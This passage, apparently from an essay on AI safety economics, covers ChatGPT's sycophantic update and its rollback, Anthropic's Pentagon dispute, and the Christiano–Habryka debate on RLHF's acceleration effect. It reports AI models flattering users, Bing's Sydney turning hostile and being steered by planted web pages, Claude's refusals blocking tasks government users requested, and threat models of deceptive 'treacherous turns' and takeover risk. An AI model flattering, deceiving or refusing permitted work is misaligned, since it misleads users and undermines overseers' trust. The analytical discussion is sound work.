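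OpenAI's automated tests of the update before its release generally had good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and most of the safety tests that could block a release checked whether the model would help malicious users. The company also gave the update to a small group of users, who liked it, and compared their reactions with those of other users. This comparison was poorly suited to detecting the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the users' approval and chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

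OpenAI withdrew the new version quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. Willison (2025) called the fault "a big story" and wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

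Defenders of the race to the top can point out that no regulator had to act. Within five days of the first release, complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring led it to fix a fault that made the product less safe. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

Critics can point out that customers' approval helped cause the flattery. OpenAI had added a signal that measured what users liked, and the users who tried the resulting model liked it. One explanation for the later outcry is that a flattering answer pleases the person who receives it but looks absurd to everyone else who reads it. If so, the complaints depended on how extreme the flattery was. Milder flattery was still common in the models that Anthropic tested that summer. Public complaints removed the version people laughed at,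 but there is much less reason to think they would remove a milder one.

### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a customer that objected to a safeguard. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did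 not anticipate.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said his department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply chain risk.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, though it had an incentive not to underestimate the loss. In April, an appeals court declined to suspend the label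 and called the financial risk "relatively contained".

The courts have since split. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington sided with the department, by two votes to one, in a case about a parallel label under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

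Only part of this loss came from the market. Any customer may take its business elsewhere, and the California court said the department could too. The ban on contractors is a penalty that only a government can impose. Still, the lost contract is a clear case of a negative safety premium, because the buyer valued the product more without the restriction. Claude's built-in refusals had annoyed government users before. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the appeals court's finding that the refusals had stopped the model more than once from doing tasks those users requested.

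Consumers seem to have reacted differently, and Claude's app rose in Apple's download charts. Chart positions reflect current installs and are weak evidence of how many people will keep using an app or pay for it. By June, 34 per cent of Zou's respondents had used Claude in the past month, but few used it as their main assistant. Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41 per cent placed it among their three most trusted assistants. The equivalent figures were 54 per cent for ChatGPT and 60 per cent for Gemini. Claude's figure was far higher among its users, at 76 per cent, though people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try it. Without a similar survey from before the dispute, nobody can say how much the refusal helped.

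The refusal also won support from employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief on Anthropic's side in a personal capacity. This fits the part of Amodei's theory about staff and recruits. But if Hegseth described his other suppliers correctly, OpenAI and Google had not joined Anthropic in asking for the limits.

### Harms that customers can see

Customers press developers hardest to fix faults that hurt the customers themselves and soon become obvious. Inaccurate answers are the best example, and accuracy came first among companies of every size in Morning Consult's survey. Other examples are ChatGPT's extreme flattery in April 2025 and the hostility of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot. Customers notice needless refusals just as easily, so they also push developers away from excessive caution, and sometimes from justified caution.

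Some harms fall on people who are not customers. If Anthropic stopped screening Claude's conversations for help with weapons, the product would look slightly better to almost every customer until somebody carried out an attack. In the Pentagon dispute, too, the people the military might watch or target were not the ones buying Claude.

Other harms reach the user too late or too gradually to affect a purchase. Someone may enjoy every conversation with a mildly flattering assistant and make worse decisions for a year without connecting the two. A catastrophe caused by a future system is the extreme case, because no customer has experienced one and nobody could switch supplier afterwards.

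Zou's respondents protected their privacy more when they knew what companies did with their conversations, so published test results might help buyers notice some hidden harms and reward safer products. This works best when the buyer is also the person at risk. A company that learns its supplier has weak protection against weapons misuse still has little private reason to pay for stronger protection.

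RLHF has a similar weakness, since it rewards what people prefer at a glance, and customers comparing two assistants judge in much the same way. Competition for customers is therefore good at correcting mistakes that human raters would also notice but poor at correcting those they would miss, so the adoption problem remains for the latter.

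## Estimates of how much the work sped AI up

The sixth claim is that the gains from profitable safety methods outweigh the speed-up, but nobody has measured the speed-up. The most detailed public attempt to guess its size is an exchange on LessWrong in early 2023 between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka. Neither was neutral, since Christiano was assessing his own work and Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI.

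### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT, defends the work he did at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge a model's actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and because a capable model might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers (a "treacherous turn").

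Christiano had ideas for fixing these problems, but before 2017 most machine-learning researchers weren't interested in the deeper difficulties because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons. He wanted to get past that stage. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that real human feedback would make a more compelling demonstration.

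Christiano gives several reasons why the work was valuable. Most people won't work on a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. Researchers also learn more about which failures occur by building the system than by reasoning in advance. Debate and other more ambitious proposals use the same components, especially a reward learned from an expensive judge. Finally, safety researchers gain practice at making ideas work, which they would never get if they avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful. He says Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated, even though engineers can build complicated things in small steps.

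He did not claim that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He thought each project needed its own argument that it addresses an important failure. He was most interested in failures too rare to show up in training, questions where human judges can't recognise the right answer, and models that seem to know something they aren't telling people. He also wanted researchers to create small, controlled examples of AI deceiving its overseers. None of these areas of research involves making a chatbot's answers more popular.

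### His answers to the objections

Christiano replied to the objection that RLHF sped up AI by arguing that it was not very important to AI companies' revenue at the time. He said imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good answers, worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more later, but thought somebody else would have built it by then. He also thought safety researchers' accidental contribution to progress should be small, because they were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

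He also thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. That might suit someone whose goal is lower taxes, but it is a poor way to reduce the harm taxes do.

Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to look well behaved. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without it, or train them with a weak judge and check the results with a stronger one. He expected that, without RLHF, companies would try "a thousand other hacks" before looking for a deeper solution. He was less certain about whether RLHF is more dangerous than imitation. He thought it probably wasn't among equally useful models, but he wanted experiments.

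The objection he took most seriously was that training on human judgments can never produce safe powerful AI. He accepted that if this were true, most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF would not be real. He disagreed because the known difficulties mostly arise at some unknown point beyond human ability, and because he thought the arguments that AI will learn to deceive its trainers could justify about 50 per cent confidence but not 90. Nobody could settle this in 2023, so his case for the work depends on a disputed judgment about the future as well as on the size of the speed-up.

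In a footnote added long after he published the essay, he wildly guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top 10. He estimated that his work sped AI up by a few tenths of a per cent, perhaps bringing powerful AI "a few days" closer. The two figures agree, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. The estimate covers only his own contribution, not everything that followed from RLHF.

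### Ten billion dollars

In a reply to Christiano's essay, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed most of this to RLHF, which he called the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that if companies had been about to build RLHF anyway, they would not have left GPT-3 without it for a year and a half. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which helps his point. The only other company with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

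Christiano disputed the attribution. He thought three other things mattered more: OpenAI had trained the model to converse with the public instead of serving software developers, it had made the model easy to try, and people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought a similar assistant trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. He also thought somebody would soon have closed the gap between what people believed about AI and what it could do, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

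He also thought the $10 billion estimate was too high. GPT-3, GPT-4, OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and better chips had all influenced investment, and he suspected that applying Habryka's method to each of them would credit them with far more investment in total than had occurred.

Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what Google, Microsoft and others spent internally. He thought this could vary by about half from year to year, and that products such as ChatGPT accounted for about half of the variation. Products would therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8 to 20 per cent of that. He thought this was reasonable for the fastest-growing AI product of its time.

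The disagreement shrank when Christiano saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 per cent of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was probably willing to accept an increase of that size. He estimated that it would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT, including effects other than money, was one to four weeks. He also defended Habryka's original figure by pointing out that the variances of independent causes add up, where variance is the square of the typical swing. If total investment typically varies by $100 billion, then 100 independent causes could each produce a swing of $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

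Habryka estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money following ChatGPT was more likely than other AI investment to go straight towards general AI, so each dollar would speed up progress perhaps three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than the investment figures suggested, and from the likelihood that the extra money would attract more. After reports that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

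These inputs were guesses, and the multiplier was the weakest. Habryka said he had previously guessed, at random, that money spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to hasten general AI as money spent directly on building it. Another commenter questioned the total. He calculated that if four technology companies each spent $50 billion, each could hire about 55,000 people, though each already employed only 100,000 to 200,000. He thought this implausible and suggested $50 billion for the major companies combined. With Habryka's $100 billion for startups and new organisations, the total would be $150 billion. The same $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT would then be nearly 7 per cent of the total, a larger share because the total is smaller.

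| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's effect owed to RLHF | Small, since imitation would have done nearly as well | At least half |
| Implied speed-up from RLHF | Probably days | At least 4–8 weeks |

The last row follows from the other two. The estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of four to eight, but the dispute over RLHF's share may matter just as much, because RLHF could account for almost none of ChatGPT's effect or most of it. The table also omits some of Habryka's concerns. He worried most about the number of companies racing, and he thought Microsoft and Google were less careful and harder to regulate than the AI companies then in the lead.

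### Two OpenAI models

Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, offer some evidence on whether imitation would have done nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Both belong to the GPT-3.5 family, but OpenAI trained the first to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and the second with a preference model and reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the second days before ChatGPT.

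Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed, saying he had seen a large improvement with text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one at the next step. But another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and noticed on ChatGPT's first day that it was much better at dialogue, though he acknowledged that he might have written poor prompts for the older model.

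Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is an imperfect test of RLHF. OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, and may have improved the second in other ways. More importantly, text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows roughly what the reinforcement learning step added and is little evidence of what OpenAI would have had without any human judgments. Some participants counted training on highly rated answers as a kind of RLHF, and by that definition both models used it. The modest difference Christiano described therefore supports his claim about one algorithm better than it supports any claim that human feedback was commercially unimportant.

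### Bing's early chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, also known as Sydney, to its Bing search engine, and it was hostile to some users. Habryka saw this as the test that he and Christiano needed. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft had trained the chatbot for a few months by ordinary supervised training on chat transcripts, without OpenAI's RLHF system. If so, Habryka argued, the best available alternative to RLHF had produced an "economically unviable" product, and Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

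A reply under Christiano's essay suggested that Microsoft had simply done the training badly. Sydney repeated itself often, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were also trained without RLHF. Habryka found poor data a plausible explanation, but he was sceptical and offered to bet on it. Branwen added that Sydney could search the web. Some users planted pages for it to find so they could steer it, which ordinary tests of a language model would not measure.

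One commenter guessed that supervised training and RLHF may produce similar good answers but differ more in how often they produce terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst answers, because journalists will publish them. Both sides could then be right, since RLHF could add little to average quality and still determine whether a product is fit to sell. Other buyers may care less about bad answers. Another participant said he often generated five answers and chose the best, so a few bad ones didn't matter to him.

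The guess fits OpenAI's later training of GPT-4, which used RLHF and a separate reward for refusing harmful requests. If it is right, safety training was the commercially decisive part, which is awkward for Christiano. But the evidence from Sydney depends on an unconfirmed account of how Microsoft trained the model, and one failed product cannot show that every supervised alternative would have failed.

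### If somebody would have built it anyway

Christiano defended his work on RLHF partly by claiming that somebody would have developed it anyway. A critic replied that in that case the work had done no good either, since people with no interest in alignment would have provided the same benefits. If nobody else would have developed it, the critic argued, Christiano had caused the acceleration and the work was harmful.

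Christiano rejected both halves. "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," he wrote, and he thought most work in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. Even if he had sped AI up somewhat, he argued, that would have to be weighed against the benefits before calling the work harmful. He thought that starting earlier had let researchers move on to the next problem sooner and had encouraged companies to adopt a flexible method, in which they can change what the reward measures, instead of something cruder.

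Both sides have to assign credit and blame by the same standard. Defenders who excuse RLHF's inventors from the acceleration because other people would have done the same can't also give them full credit for every well-behaved assistant. Critics who blame the inventors for ChatGPT's whole effect on investment must also credit them with whatever safety it brought.

But harm and credit need not shrink by the same amount. Suppose the early work brought RLHF forward by a year and powerful AI forward by two weeks. Safety researchers would have gained a year to study RLHF's failures and build on it, and powerful AI would have arrived two weeks sooner. That trade looks good if they used the year well. But the extra time was worth less than Christiano had hoped. He conceded that most of the follow-up work did not succeed with GPT-3 and seemed to need larger models, so researchers could have waited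 for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on much smaller models, and said he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

Habryka recalled that in earlier conversations people had told him a lack of RLHF was not holding back commercial products, which made the work seem harmless, and that nobody else was likely to do it soon, which made it seem valuable. After ChatGPT, he thought the first claim had clearly been wrong.

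### Slower now, faster later

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have gained less time than it seemed to. If models stay awkward to use, people underestimate them and invest less. This creates an overhang of unused potential, and when people notice it, investment jumps and progress becomes more abrupt. Christiano preferred that the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because companies could increase their spending much further and faster after the cheaper one. He also expected researchers to do most of their effective safety work on systems close to being dangerous, which makes time near the end more valuable than time at the beginning.

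He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF. If they cancelled 60 per cent, for example, a two-week delay would be worth as much as a delay of five or six days.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the related argument that developers should keep using as much of the world's computing power as they can. They say that intelligence probably has thresholds, so gradual investment does not guarantee gradual change. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might soon discover better algorithms and chip designs, and then thousands of fast copies could run on the same machines. If training takes far more computing power than running the AI, the same hardware can run many copies as soon as training ends. They add that faster exposure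 to more capable AI doesn't teach anyone how to make it care about what its designers intended. They also note that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify OpenAI's speed, and then set out to build far more computing hardware.

Their objections apply better to the argument about hardware than to Christiano's argument about perception. ChatGPT did make many people notice AI sooner, including people who might regulate it. But it also attracted money for more chips, and if companies use up an overhang by building more hardware, the overhang returns.

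Christiano did not think the argument excused racing. He has said that OpenAI's effect on the pace of AI was a significant downside that the company did not adequately consider, though he thinks LessWrong overestimates it. He thinks having less overhang was worth more than the extra safety research that a slower pace would have allowed in those early years, but less than the time to grow that the safety community lost.

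### A break-even sum

A simple calculation shows how large a safety gain has to be to justify a speed-up. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose each day of preparation before powerful AI arrives lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. A method that removes *t* days must then lower the risk by more than

0.01 × *t* percentage points

to be worth having.

| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Safety gain needed |
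|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Christiano's "few days" for his own work | 0.03 points |
| 14 days | His upper estimate for a lasting 2 to 5 per cent rise in investment | 0.14 points |
| 70 days | The same two weeks, multiplied by Habryka's highest figure of five | 0.7 points |

If the total risk is 20 per cent, the middle row requires RLHF to remove less than a hundredth of it. RLHF may not achieve even that, because a method that makes chatbots polite may remove none of the risk from much more capable systems. Suppose RLHF lowers the risk by 0.5 points, unless the problem is as hard as in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, where it doesn't lower the risk at all. If that scenario has a one-in-three chance, the expected gain is 0.33 points, which is enough to justify speeding AI up by 14 days but not by 70. The gain is smaller if developers respond to safer methods by taking more risk.

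The effect of each day of speed-up is also uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover at 75 per cent with almost no effort to prevent it and 7 per cent if governments cooperate on a ten-year slowdown with extensive safety work. Spreading the difference evenly over ten years gives almost 0.019 percentage points a day, so a 14-day speed-up would raise the risk by 0.26 points. This probably overstates the value of time alone, since the slowdown also brings more money and cooperation. Christiano once guessed that a year of acceleration lowers the chance of survival by less than one point, which is under 0.003 points a day, or less than 0.04 points for 14 days.

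Part of this difference comes from which days are lost. If safety research grows mainly because AI becomes more impressive, an early speed-up removes days from a period when few people were working on the problem. Christiano pointed out that little work on reducing AI risk was done in a week in 2018. But if the field grows on its own schedule, as researchers train students and institutions form, a speed-up removes days from the end, when the most people are working. The days gained in Greenblatt's slowdown are also worth more because researchers can spend them studying very capable systems.

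Delay can also do harm. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, many of whom would die of other causes while waiting. In his models, accepting a high risk of catastrophe is often better for these people, and for many parameter settings the best plan is to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. On that view, an early speed-up from RLHF could be a benefit, as long as companies do pause. Someone who also counts future generations would give much more weight to the catastrophe.

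*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI arrives on a medium schedule than on a short one, mainly because a fast arrival makes it easier for a small group to seize power. But it also estimates that the future is worth 55 to 90 per cent more on a medium schedule than on a long one, because authoritarian governments gain influence over time, so later is not always better. These estimates compare scenarios years apart and are little guide to the effect of a fortnight's difference. They do mean that the break-even calculation requires a reason to think AI is arriving too soon.

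### Anthropic's delay and the Claude 3 dispute

Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back the first Claude, which delayed its release by about six months, may have delayed powerful AI by a few weeks at most, judging by Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT. He thought that without ChatGPT's release, the public would have noticed AI's progress by about the release of GPT-4, roughly three and a half months later, and powerful AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks. Even a few weeks assumes that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. At 0.01 points a day, three weeks are worth 0.21 points, which is a real contribution if the risk is as large as Anthropic believes.

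In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than GPT-4. Some people thought the company had promised not to do this. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a later model, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Branwen got a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in late 2022. The post adds that Anthropic never made this a hard public commitment.

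The LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release on economic grounds. If OpenAI had the clearly best product, it could charge high prices, and investors would put a lot of money into it. If several companies had equally good products, investors couldn't tell who would win and would expect lower profits from all of them. The post compares investing *X* billion dollars in OpenAI with investing a third of *X* in each of two companies, which is a third less in total.

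Habryka holds the opposite view, that ChatGPT increased spending by making Google and Microsoft compete. Both effects could occur, since lower expected profits discourage investors while the fear of falling behind makes large companies spend their own money. The post gives no evidence about which effect is larger, but the response to ChatGPT favours Habryka's view. A commenter also asked whether the argument implied that competition leads to worse products.

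Many of the replies under *Anthropic AI made the right call* concerned honesty more than speed. In a poll of LessWrong readers, most did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI, but some still objected to Anthropic breaking what they had taken to be a promise. An Anthropic employee thought the confusion came from "honest miscommunication" passed from person to person. He had talked to senior staff regularly before he joined and had never heard of such a promise. Another participant offered to bet against his explanation. One commenter suggested a third possibility, that staff knew about the misunderstanding and let it stand because it helped the company.

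One latecomer to the argument found it implausible that anyone had believed the promise never to advance the state of the art, writing that almost no commercial organisation of more than a few people could keep such a commitment. If he is right, such promises are a poor foundation for a race to the top, since rivals have little reason to match a promise they expect the leader to break. The release of Claude 3 may also have sped AI up by more than a few days. One defender thought it probably did little harm, but estimated a speedup of three months in the worst case, in which rivals learned from the model where to direct their research. That is about 0.9 points in the break-even calculation.

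### Did Anthropic's founders start the race?

In 2025 critics extended the charge to work done before Anthropic existed. They relied heavily on journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, which describes how Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of the most powerful chips then available, all at once. Researchers on other projects considered a few dozen chips a large number, and some of Amodei's colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Several future founders of Anthropic also published the 2020 research on scaling laws, which showed how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Its publication gave rivals evidence that larger models would probably be worth building.

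The critics estimated that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that this group had removed most of the obstacles. As evidence that nobody else was about to do the same, they noted that a senior Google researcher had urged the company after GPT-3 to combine its computing resources and train one giant model, but its leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them.

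Christiano thought the best argument for a harmful effect was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models, not that they had worked on RLHF. If the founders brought powerful AI forward by two years, the harm at the break-even rate of 0.01 points a day would be 7.3 points, about 50 times the harm of a two-week speed-up from RLHF. But a product that arrives two years early does not bring powerful AI forward by two years, because other companies would have caught up faster once they understood what was possible. If a tenth of the effect lasted, the harm would be 0.73 points, close to the highest estimate for RLHF.

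It is also hard to say how much of the effect these people caused. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work at OpenAI, and both Altman and Greg Brockman supported it. The critics acknowledged this and described their case as deliberately one-sided.

An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the critics' factual claims were wrong, though he did not go through them in detail, and that he did not consider Hao a reliable source on the company. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, accepted that it was fair to criticize investing in AI while worrying about it. But he thought the founders would have raised the money elsewhere, as other groups that left OpenAI did, and that Anthropic would then have had ordinary venture capitalists behind it from the start. His reply is about the investors' responsibility and does little to defend the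 founders, who could have chosen not to start a competing company.

Another defender argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on capabilities, the main result is that people who don't worry will do all of that work. He asked how much the refusal would have to delay AI to be worth that. He also thought it was an advantage that language models arrived earlier, when computers were less powerful, because this gave people more time to study each generation. This repeats Christiano's overhang argument and has the same weakness, since excitement about the models also attracted money for more computers.

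Estimates in days of acceleration also leave out the possible harm of shrinking the leading company's lead. One of Greenblatt's plans relies on that company using a lead of two to nine months to work on safety before it goes further. A speed-up that moves every company forward equally doesn't change the lead, but an extra company near the frontier can shorten it. The harm depends on what the leader would have done with the time. If OpenAI would have spent a long lead on new products, a strong Anthropic does little harm by shortening it, and Anthropic might even take the lead and use the time well.

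In 2026 critics disputed that last hope. They objected to an essay by Amodei that they said implied Anthropic could build powerful AI without unreasonable risk if it had a small lead and used that lead to take extra care. One safety researcher wrote that he did not think the company had the problem covered. Others blamed Amodei for publicly arguing that trying to coordinate with China was pointless, because this argument could speed up the race by discouraging governments from slowing it.

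Some critics would prefer Anthropic to stay in business but deliberately trail its rivals. One guessed that a model 25 per cent worse would be nearly as profitable. Leike thought even a 10 per cent performance loss might be prohibitive, and business buyers have said they chose Claude mainly for its ability. A company that trailed by that much would probably keep some customers, but it would have less money for safety research and less influence over its rivals.
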